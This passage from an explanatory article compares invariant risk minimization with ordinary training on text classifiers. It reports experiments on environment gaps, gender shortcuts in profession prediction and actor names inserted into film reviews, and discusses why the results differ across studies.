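Without noise, the topic of a news article is easy to recognise from its words, so ERM relied less on the shortcut and did better than IRM. The helpfulness of a review is harder to judge, and IRM did better than ERM on that task even without noise.

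### How different must the environments be?

The same study varied the gap between the two training environments. For the label-generated shortcut and selection bias, it kept the shortcut's average strength at 85%, so a gap of 20 points meant strengths of 75% and 95%. The fixed average made the shortcut equally useful to ERM at every gap, unlike in the Colored MNIST comparison with error rates of 20% and 80%.

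With no gap, IRM did no better than ERM, as the theory predicts. A small gap was often enough for IRM to start discarding the shortcut, and its accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened.

### Gender and actors' names

Two further experiments used less artificial cues. In the first, the model predicted a person's profession from a short biography. Each task paired a profession held mostly by men with one held mostly by women, such as physician and nurse. The researchers resampled real biographies so that gender matched the profession's usual pattern 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. They also added 25% label noise and raised λ to 1,000. In the test data, every person belonged to the minority gender in their profession.

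Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43.35% with ERM to 78.78% with IRM. The gain averaged 43.9 points for the five pairs with the most similar biographies and 26.9 points for the five least similar, where ERM already had better cues than gender. IRM still did slightly worse than guessing on attorneys and paralegals, though it raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%.

The other test inserted actors' names into 5% of a set of film reviews. Morgan Freeman's name went with positive reviews and Adam Sandler's with negative ones, always in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. DistilBERT may already associate these names with certain kinds of film, so they may not be neutral markers.

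| Test reviews | ERM | IRM, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name matches the sentiment | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name contradicts the sentiment | 57.4% | 67.1% |

A misleading name reduced accuracy by an average of 18.6 points with ERM and 4.9 points with IRM at λ = 100. But average accuracy over all three kinds of review fell from 73.9% with ERM to 70.4% with IRM. With λ = 10, IRM's average accuracy was 74.5%, but a misleading name still reduced accuracy by 14.6 points.

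The 4.9-point figure also combines two opposite effects. At λ = 100, a misleading name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points but raised it on positive reviews by 5.1. The model still responded to the names, but on positive reviews it had started to respond in the opposite way.

### Why do the results differ?

Whether IRM beats ordinary training depends partly on whether the training environments expose the shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues tested this directly by varying the gap, though only with a frozen encoder. Applying the same explanation to DomainBed and WILDS is an inference. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in their datasets other than Colored MNIST, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not how they relate to their labels. If so, there may be no unstable relation for IRM to remove.

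The strength of the shortcut also matters. In controlled experiments from the two language studies, ERM did worse as Dranker and colleagues strengthened the bias and as Grunenwald and colleagues added label noise. Many constructed tests include such noise to make the shortcut more reliable than the intended features, but in a real problem the shortcut may not be more reliable.

The model's flexibility is a plausible explanation, but it has less direct support. A linear head with 768 weights cannot memorise 80,000 noisy labels, but a fully fine-tuned network may fit its training data so closely that IRMv1 loses its advantage, as in the simulations by Wald and colleagues. The two language studies trained different amounts of the model, but they also differed in task, label noise and tuning, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of freezing the encoder. Grunenwald and colleagues leave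 fully fine-tuned models to future work.

They acknowledge other limits. Inserted words only approximate the diffuse differences in style and vocabulary between real sources. Their classes were also equally common in every environment. When the label shapes the text, as a film's genre shapes its description, a change in how common each genre is can change the best prediction even if the descriptions of each genre stay the same. IRM could then reject useful features. They also didn't compare IRM with methods such as group DRO, so their results don't show whether it would have beaten simpler ways of rebalancing the same data.
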